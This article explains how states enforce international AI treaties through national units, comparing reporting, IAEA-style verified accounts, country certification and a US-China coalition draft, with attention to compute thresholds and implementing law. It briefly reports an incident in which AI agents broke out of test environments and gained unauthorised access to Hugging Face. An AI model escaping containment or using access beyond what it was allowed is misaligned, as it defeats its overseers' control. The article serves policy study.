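# National units that enforce international AI treaties: powers, human rights review and work with a global monitoring body

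## What an AI treaty requires of a state, and which treaties exist

An international AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept legal duties about how people develop or use artificial intelligence. The companies that train AI models, the data centres that house the chips and the public agencies that run AI systems are subject to national law, and an international organisation generally has no power to search or fine them. A state that joins such a treaty therefore needs a domestic body with these powers. A national unit, whatever its official name, is the body that enforces the treaty within the state's jurisdiction.

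As of December 2026, the only binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which is not yet in force. AI treaties with international inspections exist only as drafts. Current knowledge about running a national unit comes from the convention's text, European Union law, and older regimes in fields such as nuclear material and chemical weapons.

### From signature to enforcement

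An AI treaty might require each state to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a very large AI model without a licence. Signing the treaty would not immediately change anything for the country's developers. A state's signature shows that it accepts the text and may join. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for such agreements, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. This weak duty does not oblige anyone to start issuing licences.

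Ratification is the state's formal consent to the treaty's duties, and it usually follows a domestic vote. In the United States, for example, two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, which is one reason the country often signs treaties without ratifying them.

Even then the duties may not apply yet, because a treaty enters into force only once it meets a condition in its own text, typically a minimum number of ratifications. From that date it binds only the states that have ratified it.

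The developer in the example still has no duty of its own until the state passes an implementing law, a national statute that turns the state's treaty duties into duties of people and companies. In the United Kingdom, courts will not apply a treaty against a company until Parliament has legislated. The Dutch constitution lets some treaty clauses bind people directly, but a clause that requires each state to "take measures" is hard for a Dutch judge to apply because it names no licensing office and sets no penalty. The implementing law would have to define a very large model, name the office that grants licences and set the fine for training such a model without a licence.

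The last step is enforcement, which the national unit carries out by receiving applications, checking sites and punishing developers that never applied. If the unit does nothing, other states have a claim against the unit's state, not against the developer. Under the Vienna Convention, that state cannot use a gap in its own law as a defence.

A country can stall at any step, for example by ratifying a treaty without passing a law, or by passing a law without hiring anyone to enforce it. The law can also come first, as in the EU, which passed its main AI statute before it ratified the treaty.

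Many signed documents are political texts rather than treaties. British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 12 November 2026. It covers computing infrastructure, defence, and cooperation between the two countries' AI testing bodies, and it closes by stating that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Few political texts are so explicit. Where there is no such disclaimer, the signs of a treaty are clauses on ratification and entry into force, and verbs of obligation ("shall") rather than intention.

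### National authorities and task forces

Treaties use different names for the national unit, but the usual terms are "national authority" and "competent authority". "Competent" means only that national law has made the body responsible for the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges each member to designate or establish a National Authority as its point of contact with the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems on the European market, uses "national competent authorities". The Framework Convention is less specific and requires effective oversight mechanisms, which could be one body or several.

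A national authority is a standing body that a state designates under a treaty to carry it out and to deal with the global body, which is the international organisation or conference that monitors whether states keep the treaty. A task force, by contrast, is a group drawn from several agencies for a set job, and is often temporary and without legal powers of its own.

The United Kingdom set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to study the most advanced models. No statute let the taskforce demand access to them, so it depended on developers' agreement. Later that year it became a permanent institute, now the AI Security Institute, which is the British partner for sharing testing methods in the statement with Norway. Becoming permanent did not by itself give it the power to compel anyone. A task force can still be the right tool for a state preparing to join a treaty, since somebody has to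 count the data centres, find out which ministries already hold relevant powers and draft the bill. But a company could legally refuse to give a task force access.

### Training compute

Many proposals for AI treaties attach their duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models of the common design there is a rule of thumb:

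training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and roughly four more to work out how to correct the model. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, so this model would fall a little below that threshold.

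A compute threshold is attractive to treaty drafters because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, so a threshold can cover a small group of developers and exempt university laboratories and most businesses. Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs at best around 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. If it achieves 40% of that, 10,000 such chips need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of that size draws megawatts of power, and an inspector can check its electricity bills and the records of its chip supplier and landlord without reading the model's code.

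Training compute has well-known weaknesses as a measure. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold written into a treaty goes out of date. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or use more compute when the model answers questions, and the training total doesn't fully capture either. Training compute is better for deciding which models need closer scrutiny than for measuring danger, and a treaty that relies on it needs a way to revise the threshold without a new round of ratifications.

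Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit both the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways open to verification, reporting and independent audit. No state has yet accepted such a scheme in a treaty.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drew up the existing treaty, the Framework Convention. According to a Council of Europe (2026) notice on Albania's signature, the treaty aims to keep the use of AI systems fully in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lays down principles, calls for remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed, and requires states to assess and manage AI's risks and impacts. It contains no compute threshold and no international inspectorate.

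Negotiations began in the spring of 2022 and took about two years. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, though civil society groups, companies and states from outside Europe also took part. China did not participate. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories signed it that day.

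The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026:

| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
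| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisation (1) | European Union | 15 May 2026 |

The EU ratified the convention after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. No report of another ratification had appeared by early December.

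The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed from the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

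The EU counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, since it is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, and they have little reason to hurry because EU law makes the Union's agreements binding on them anyway. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The convention did not enter into force in 2025, and there is no ratified United Nations AI treaty with its own inspectors, although some web pages claim otherwise.

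Each state decides how far the convention will reach companies. The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a state may either apply the convention's own principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Three signatories have recorded their choice in the treaty database. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, and is the clearest example so far of how a treaty reaches companies. The convention binds the Union, the AI Act binds anyone who sells or uses an AI system in Europe, and national authorities and the European Commission enforce the Act. The treaty changes little in this case, because European companies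 would owe the same duties without it.

The GPPi study concludes that this flexibility on the private sector, along with an exemption for national security uses, will likely make the treaty less effective, but that these compromises also keep it open to more states. Both conclusions seem right. Because of the flexibility, two countries could ratify the same text and set up very different national units, one supervising every company that sells an AI system and the other looking mainly at government departments.

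### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

In autumn 2026, governments produced two further texts. Neither is a treaty, but both describe mechanisms that would need national units.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the first on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, after a summer of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments. In the best-known incident, in July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) gained unauthorised access to the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal security tests. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

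*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page text by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

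That last demand goes furthest towards a global body for AI, and the word "explore" made it easy to sign. The text doesn't specify who would carry out verification inside each country, or what an institution could ask of a state whose developers refused.

Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed the Call at its launch:

- from Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
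- from elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

France joined on 23 September, and by 25 September Perspektif counted 26 countries. The United Kingdom, Italy, Poland, the United States and China were missing. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the absence of the United States and China left open what global rules for the most advanced models could achieve. Three years earlier, both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a much vaguer statement on AI risk from a summit in Britain.

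The second text came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the name used here. Unusually, companies signed it alongside governments. The state signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

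The signatories commit to evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) under a common framework and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Policy makers promise whistleblowers confidential channels. The wording on incidents is more cautious. The signatories recognise the value of aligning their reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

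The Declaration's key passage for national units is a commitment to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This wording resembles that of a treaty with national enforcement, but the Declaration does not say which authorities it means or oblige anyone to create them. In a country with no body competent for frontier models, there is no authority to establish or recognize the standards, or to oversee compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, which is a fair description of its legal force. If any of the nine signatory governments later drafts a law, the text may still be useful as a record of what they and nine companies were willing to sign.

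OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, whose government did not sign. An American authority would be best placed to enter their offices and to order a halt to a training run there. A French or Canadian authority can set conditions for selling a model in its own country and inspect sites there, but it can affect a training run in another country only indirectly.

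### China and the United States

China has backed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The signing followed in the same city in July 2026. In its 2025 proposal, the Chinese government presented the organisation mainly as a place to share AI capacity with developing countries and to align rules and standards, not as an inspectorate. Further steps are also needed after signature before a treaty affects companies. Members will need national units only if they take on duties that have to be enforced at home, and a forum for cooperation can run for decades with only liaison offices.

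The US government opposes international regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. Its absence from both of the autumn texts is consistent with this position. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held that July, had already concluded that the United States and China were moving further apart.

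The United States signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, under the previous administration, and the treaty table still lists its signature. The country has not ratified the convention, so American agencies have nothing to enforce under it.

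## Dividing enforcement between the state and the global body

The states negotiating a treaty have to decide which jobs to give national units and which to give the global body. Only then can a legislature decide which powers its unit needs. If a treaty limits the training compute that a developer may use, the jobs include setting the limit, revising it when it goes out of date, and licensing the training runs that the treaty still allows. They also include collecting declarations, which are formal reports of facilities, chips or activities, and sending inspectors to check them. If the checks reveal a breach, someone has to rule on it and punish it.

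Judging and punishing violations happens at two levels, because a company can break national law and a state can break the treaty. A national court can fine a company but can do little about a government that ignores its promises to other governments, so even a treaty that leaves almost everything to states needs some arrangement between them for dealing with states that break it.

The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, and treats the choice between a centralised and a decentralised design as an open question. Four arrangements span most of the range:

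- **Reporting.** Under the Framework Convention, states do the enforcing and report on it to a conference of the treaty's members.
- **Verified accounts.** Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps the books on its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them with its own measurements.
- **Certification.** Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a global body that would assess whole countries, with trade depending on the result.
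- **Coalition.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a group of states led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

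| Task | Reporting | Verified accounts | Certification | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | AI treaty, not yet in force | In force for nuclear material | Proposed for AI, borrowed from aviation, shipping and finance | Draft AI treaty |
| Setting rules | Treaty sets principles, states write the details | Safeguards agreements set the accounting rules, states write licensing law | Global body sets minimum standards, states put them into law | Treaty sets thresholds, technical body can change them subject to a US or Chinese veto |
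| Licensing | State, if it chooses to license | State | State | US and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs |
| Collecting declarations | State | State collects and passes them to the IAEA | State, or the global body on request | State collects and passes them to the technical body |
| Inspecting | State | State and IAEA | State inspects firms, global body audits the state | Domestic authorities and foreign inspectors |
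| Judging breaches | State judges firms, conference discusses states | State judges operators, IAEA board judges states | State judges firms, global body judges states | State judges people and firms, council judges states |
| Punishing | State punishes firms | State punishes operators, UN Security Council may act against states | State punishes firms, other states restrict trade | State punishes people and firms, coalition members act against states |

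### The case for national enforcement and its weak point

In all four arrangements the state punishes the company, mainly because an international organisation has only the authority that states have granted it. An IAEA inspector, for example, has no right to enter a power station without the host country's agreement. The EU is a partial exception, since its member states have let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models directly. No global organisation has a comparable power over AI companies.

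States also have police, courts and tax offices, and can seize servers or jail a manager who lies to an inspector. Even the coalition treaty, the most international of the four arrangements, would require each member to create or empower a domestic agency that imposes penalties.

Local knowledge matters most for smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips from abroad by its size and power draw. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. A domestic agency can require owners to register, get sales records from chip distributors and interview the technicians who build data centres.

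The remaining argument is that states join treaties voluntarily, and many dislike foreign inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body examined the most advanced firms, some of the firms' techniques would probably leak to rivals, so they favor leaving that work to the home state.

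These arguments all depend on the state wanting to enforce the treaty, but the state may itself be the violator. A government might run a secret training project in a military data centre, or tell its national unit to leave a favoured company alone. Even honest officials in the unit might have no access to the data centre. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and remarked that an inspection notice from the owner of the house might be less credible.

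In a milder version of the problem, a government openly regulates loosely to attract developers. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. An arrangement that exposes such lax regulation may not help reveal a secret project.

### Reporting to a conference

The Framework Convention leaves nearly all enforcement to states. It requires each state to have oversight mechanisms that act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Each state reports to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the treaty's members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

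Even a duty to report can influence states. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a state that departs from the international standards must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that this modest duty, and the visibility it created among states, produced a culture of compliance.

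Aviation is an easier case than AI, though, because an unsafe airline eventually has accidents that everyone can see, and other countries can refuse to let its planes land. A government that uses AI to identify dissidents at home has an incentive to leave this out of its report, and other countries have no similar way to protect themselves.

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities, so the state is the main body under supervision, but it also appoints the supervisor. To address this gap, the convention relies on the independence of the oversight mechanism and on whatever the press and the courts can do. In the Council of Europe's member states, a person can also take a violation of their rights to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. Signatories from outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan, are not subject to that court.

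### Checking the state's own accounts

Nuclear safeguards exist to show that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on the current model for inspections, INFCIRC/153, until the early 1970s. This model requires each state to run a system, usually called a state system, to account for and control nuclear material.

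The state and the IAEA agree on areas in which operators can measure everything that enters or leaves. At the facility, the operator weighs and analyses the nuclear material, records each movement and regularly takes a physical inventory. The national authority collects and checks the records, then sends reports to the IAEA in a standard format. The IAEA compares these reports with the operator's records and with other states' shipment reports. Its inspectors also count items, take their own measurements and seal containers. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

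The state keeps the "control" half of the system. It licenses the operator, decides who may hold nuclear material and prosecutes anyone who steals it. The IAEA verifies the state's findings.

The quality of a state's nuclear accounting system affects how much work the IAEA has to do. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to make full use of that system and avoid unnecessary duplication. The system's effectiveness is also one factor in how often and how intensively the agency inspects. The agency considers whether the system is independent of the operators it supervises, how promptly reports arrive, how well they agree with the agency's own measurements and how much material is unaccounted for. A country whose records are late or inconsistent can therefore expect more inspections and questions.

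A good national system reduces the IAEA's work but cannot eliminate it, because the agreement requires the IAEA to make independent measurements everywhere. In the EU, where European Commission inspectors check nuclear accounts in all member states, the Commission and the IAEA agreed in 1992 to share equipment and cut duplicate work. The IAEA still had to be able to reach its own conclusions.

Belfield would apply much of this to AI. His proposed International AI Agency would develop safeguards for the most advanced models and check whether companies and data centres followed them. It would start with light checks, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised to publish. Later it might monitor chips remotely, using cryptography that hides what the chips are computing, and inspect randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

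A national unit would keep a register of large chip clusters. The global body could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, then visit a few sites to read serial numbers. This is easier because few companies make up much of the supply chain. Belfield reports that many steps in making AI chips each have only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

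The analogy has a serious limit, however. Enriched uranium that is still in its sealed container has not gone into a bomb, but a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without leaving its rack. An AI agency would have to check how people use the chips as well as count them, and the methods for checking use are less mature.

Verified accounts guard against a dishonest state much better than reporting does, at least at declared sites. A government that removes material from a declared store has to falsify its books, which the IAEA can check against its own measurements. Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. Iraq had facilities under safeguards while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then began to use intelligence from its members and to seek wider access.

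Trager and colleagues note that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify compliance only by states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that likewise exempted the leading powers would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms or models. It would work with national regulators on minimum standards for civilian AI, then certify each country that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

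One version of the standards would require three kinds of licence, all issued nationally:

- for developing and deploying models above a threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of training compute
- for firms that use more than a certain amount of compute for training
- for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 high-end chips

A data centre could lose its licence for renting chips to an unlicensed developer, so a developer that avoided the regulator would struggle to find anywhere to train its models.

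Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones by refusing to import products they made with AI, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Aviation already works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but doesn't ground airlines itself. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

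Sanctions cost money, so each government would prefer that others impose them. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should get its certificate only if its own law already contains restrictions on trade with uncertified countries. The restrictions then apply automatically when another country loses its certificate, and a government that wants to spare the offender has to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that agreements with trade provisions were much more likely to have their intended effects.

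Poorer states might not be able to afford a competent regulator. The global body could monitor firms for them, while the home state kept the power to punish. There is a precedent for such help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States worked with ICAO staff to train Kyrgyz officials on site.

Certification deals well with compute havens, because auditors would look for lax regulation and losing market access would cancel out any gain from it. It does much less to stop secret projects, because the proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

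The trade penalty also weakens as the target gets bigger. Most countries could easily refuse AI products from a small state, but few could do without American models and chips. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, a series of others might follow. Border enforcement is also difficult because a customs officer can check where a chip came from but not which model helped to design a car.

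Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of his proposed AI agency. The agreement would combine certification with checks on firms and data centres. It would work best while a few allied countries dominate chip production. Belfield expects the agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, the second-largest AI power, so it would have no inspectors there.

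### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that no limit on the most advanced AI will hold unless the United States and China both accept it and can check on each other. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until it is safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

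Two organs would run the treaty, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body, led by the Director-General, would receive declarations, track chips, coordinate monitoring and decide which research is restricted. In an emergency the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

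The draft divides training runs into bands:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | State reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The ban would start lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. These are strict limits. The upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

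A separate hardware rule would require any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit follows from the compute thresholds. In a low-precision number format, an H100 performs at best about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, but would need about two years to train a prohibited one.

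This calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips.

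Domestic agencies would still do much of the work. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit on its territory, move the chips into declared facilities where necessary and send the technical body a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each state would also need an agency that stays in contact with researchers whose work is close to restricted research, punishes those who do restricted research and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Whistleblowers would need domestic reporting channels linked to those of the technical body.

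Scher and colleagues call the first of these jobs domestic discovery and treat international verification as a separate problem. Domestic agencies find clusters that their owners have not registered. The other members then need confidence that the agencies have not missed any and, above all, that the government has not hidden some of its own. The United States and China would therefore each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

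Of the four arrangements, this one is the strongest safeguard against a dishonest state, because a suspicious rival would have inspectors at the site. But the council acts by consensus, so either leading power could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Smaller states would have no veto. If one leading power used its veto, the other would have to choose between doing nothing and what the draft calls protective actions, which go as far as military strikes on data centres. The council would review any such action, but the state that took it could block that verdict too.

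*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up different bodies. All members would belong to a conference that elects ten of the 15 members of an executive council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. A majority of the council could approve a challenge inspection, so other members could outvote the United States or China if either tried to block one. This would also give both countries a reason not to join.

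### Matching the arrangement to the duty

A sensible rule is to leave each task with the state unless the state could gain by doing it badly, and then to add the lightest outside check that would catch poor performance. The right check depends on the subject of the duty, so it can differ between clauses of the same treaty.

Reporting to a conference suits duties that a state owes to people within its own borders, such as providing a remedy when an AI system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. The people affected know about the harm and can complain or sue, and local courts understand the law better than a foreign inspector would. Other states lose little from a breach, so they are unlikely to pay for an inspectorate. This check is weak in a country without independent courts, but the other three arrangements would probably not work much better there, since none of them gives an individual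 anywhere to complain.

Certification better suits a duty to regulate companies, such as ensuring that models are tested before release. Outsiders need to know whether the regulator does its job, and an audit can establish that without exposing each developer's secrets. The penalty is also appropriate, because countries usually regulate laxly for commercial reasons. It will work on countries that need to import chips or export AI services, but less well on the largest powers.

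Where a duty concerns physical things in known places, the global body should verify what the state reports. Several parties hold records of chips, data centres and electricity use, so the body can compare a state's declaration with independent evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well states can verify it, and a chip register is among the easier things to verify.

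A permanent foreign presence, as in the coalition draft, makes sense only if a leading power might secretly break the ban and nobody could undo the breach. Annual reports and trade measures would come too late to prevent such a breach. A permanent presence is also the most intrusive check and the hardest to negotiate, so a treaty should reserve it for the few sites where the banned activity is possible.

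Some duties don't fit any of the four. One is a ban on research, which a handful of people with ordinary computers can break. Another is following detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which face severe political obstacles according to *Verification for International AI Governance*. States can still make such promises and protect whistleblowers who report breaches, but they shouldn't rely on inspectors to ensure that the promises are kept.

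Mixed arrangements are practical. A treaty like the one Martin and Kelly propose, which would limit both the development and the deployment of advanced AI, could use verified accounts for training and certification for release. Huang recommends a framework convention followed by protocols, so that obligations can grow as states agree on them. A country could then accept inspectors under a protocol on chip declarations without giving them any say over how its courts treat an unfair welfare algorithm.

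## Writing the unit's powers and their limits into national law

A national unit can do only what its country's law allows. If a treaty caps training compute but the implementing law gives the unit no right to enter a data centre, the unit needs the owner's permission, and an owner with something to hide will refuse. The law also has to restrain the unit, because an office that can search laboratories, read trade secrets and halt research could do a lot of harm.

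No country has yet written such a law for an AI treaty with inspections. The best precedent comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals that, like AI chips, private companies make and use mostly for legitimate purposes.

### What Article VII obliges a state to do

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII, *National Implementation Measures*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to extend these prohibitions to people and companies on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, and to back them with criminal law. The state must not permit prohibited activity in any place under its control, and it must apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad.

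The duty concerning nationals abroad covers only natural persons. Copying it into an AI treaty would leave a large gap, because a developer could train a forbidden model through a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. The home state would have to make this a crime for any of its citizens who worked on the model, but it would not have to punish the company. An AI treaty should therefore explicitly cover companies, for example any firm headquartered in the state and any foreign firm that such a firm controls.

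Each state must also designate or establish a National Authority and notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's global body, when the convention enters into force for that state. It must then inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. Reporting these measures takes little effort and lets outsiders spot gaps, since anyone who reads a statute can see whether it penalises refusing entry. The remaining duties are to give other members legal assistance, help the OPCW's staff, keep its confidential information secret and put the safety of people and the environment first.

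Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no penalties and gives the National Authority only one function, to be the "national focal point for effective liaison". A state could meet that requirement with a small office in its foreign ministry. National Authorities need real powers largely because of Article VI, which the OPCW says requires states to ensure that people use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty could list the powers that every national unit must have.

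### Direct application, statutes and federal states

Courts in monist countries, such as the Netherlands, can apply some treaty clauses directly, while dualist countries, such as the United Kingdom, need a statute first. A national unit needs a statute for crimes, searches and fines in either kind of country, because courts generally cannot convict anyone unless a law had already defined the crime, and treaty clauses rarely do.

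The United States is in between. Its constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but its courts directly apply only treaties that are "self-executing". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as not self-executing. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, but no American could go to prison for violating it until Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

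Other countries drafted their statutes differently. The act on the website of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention has a schedule of treaty provisions that "shall have the force of law". Using the treaty's own text is quick and avoids paraphrasing errors, but the provisions are still written for states. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act also gives the convention the force of law, and adds its own sections on declarations, inspectors, entry, search and seizure. The act binds the state itself, and a person cannot plead official capacity or superior orders as a defence.

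Kiribati's act, in the PacLII database of Pacific island law, defines the convention to include any later amendments that bind the country. A similar clause would help an AI law because compute thresholds go out of date. Under the coalition treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the Director-General could change a threshold with immediate effect for 30 days, which is faster than most parliaments can amend a statute. But if national law updated automatically, a decision made abroad could turn a lawful training run into a crime without the developer knowing. The law could instead let a minister adopt the new threshold by published regulation, with a few days' notice before criminal penalties apply, and let parliament reject the change.

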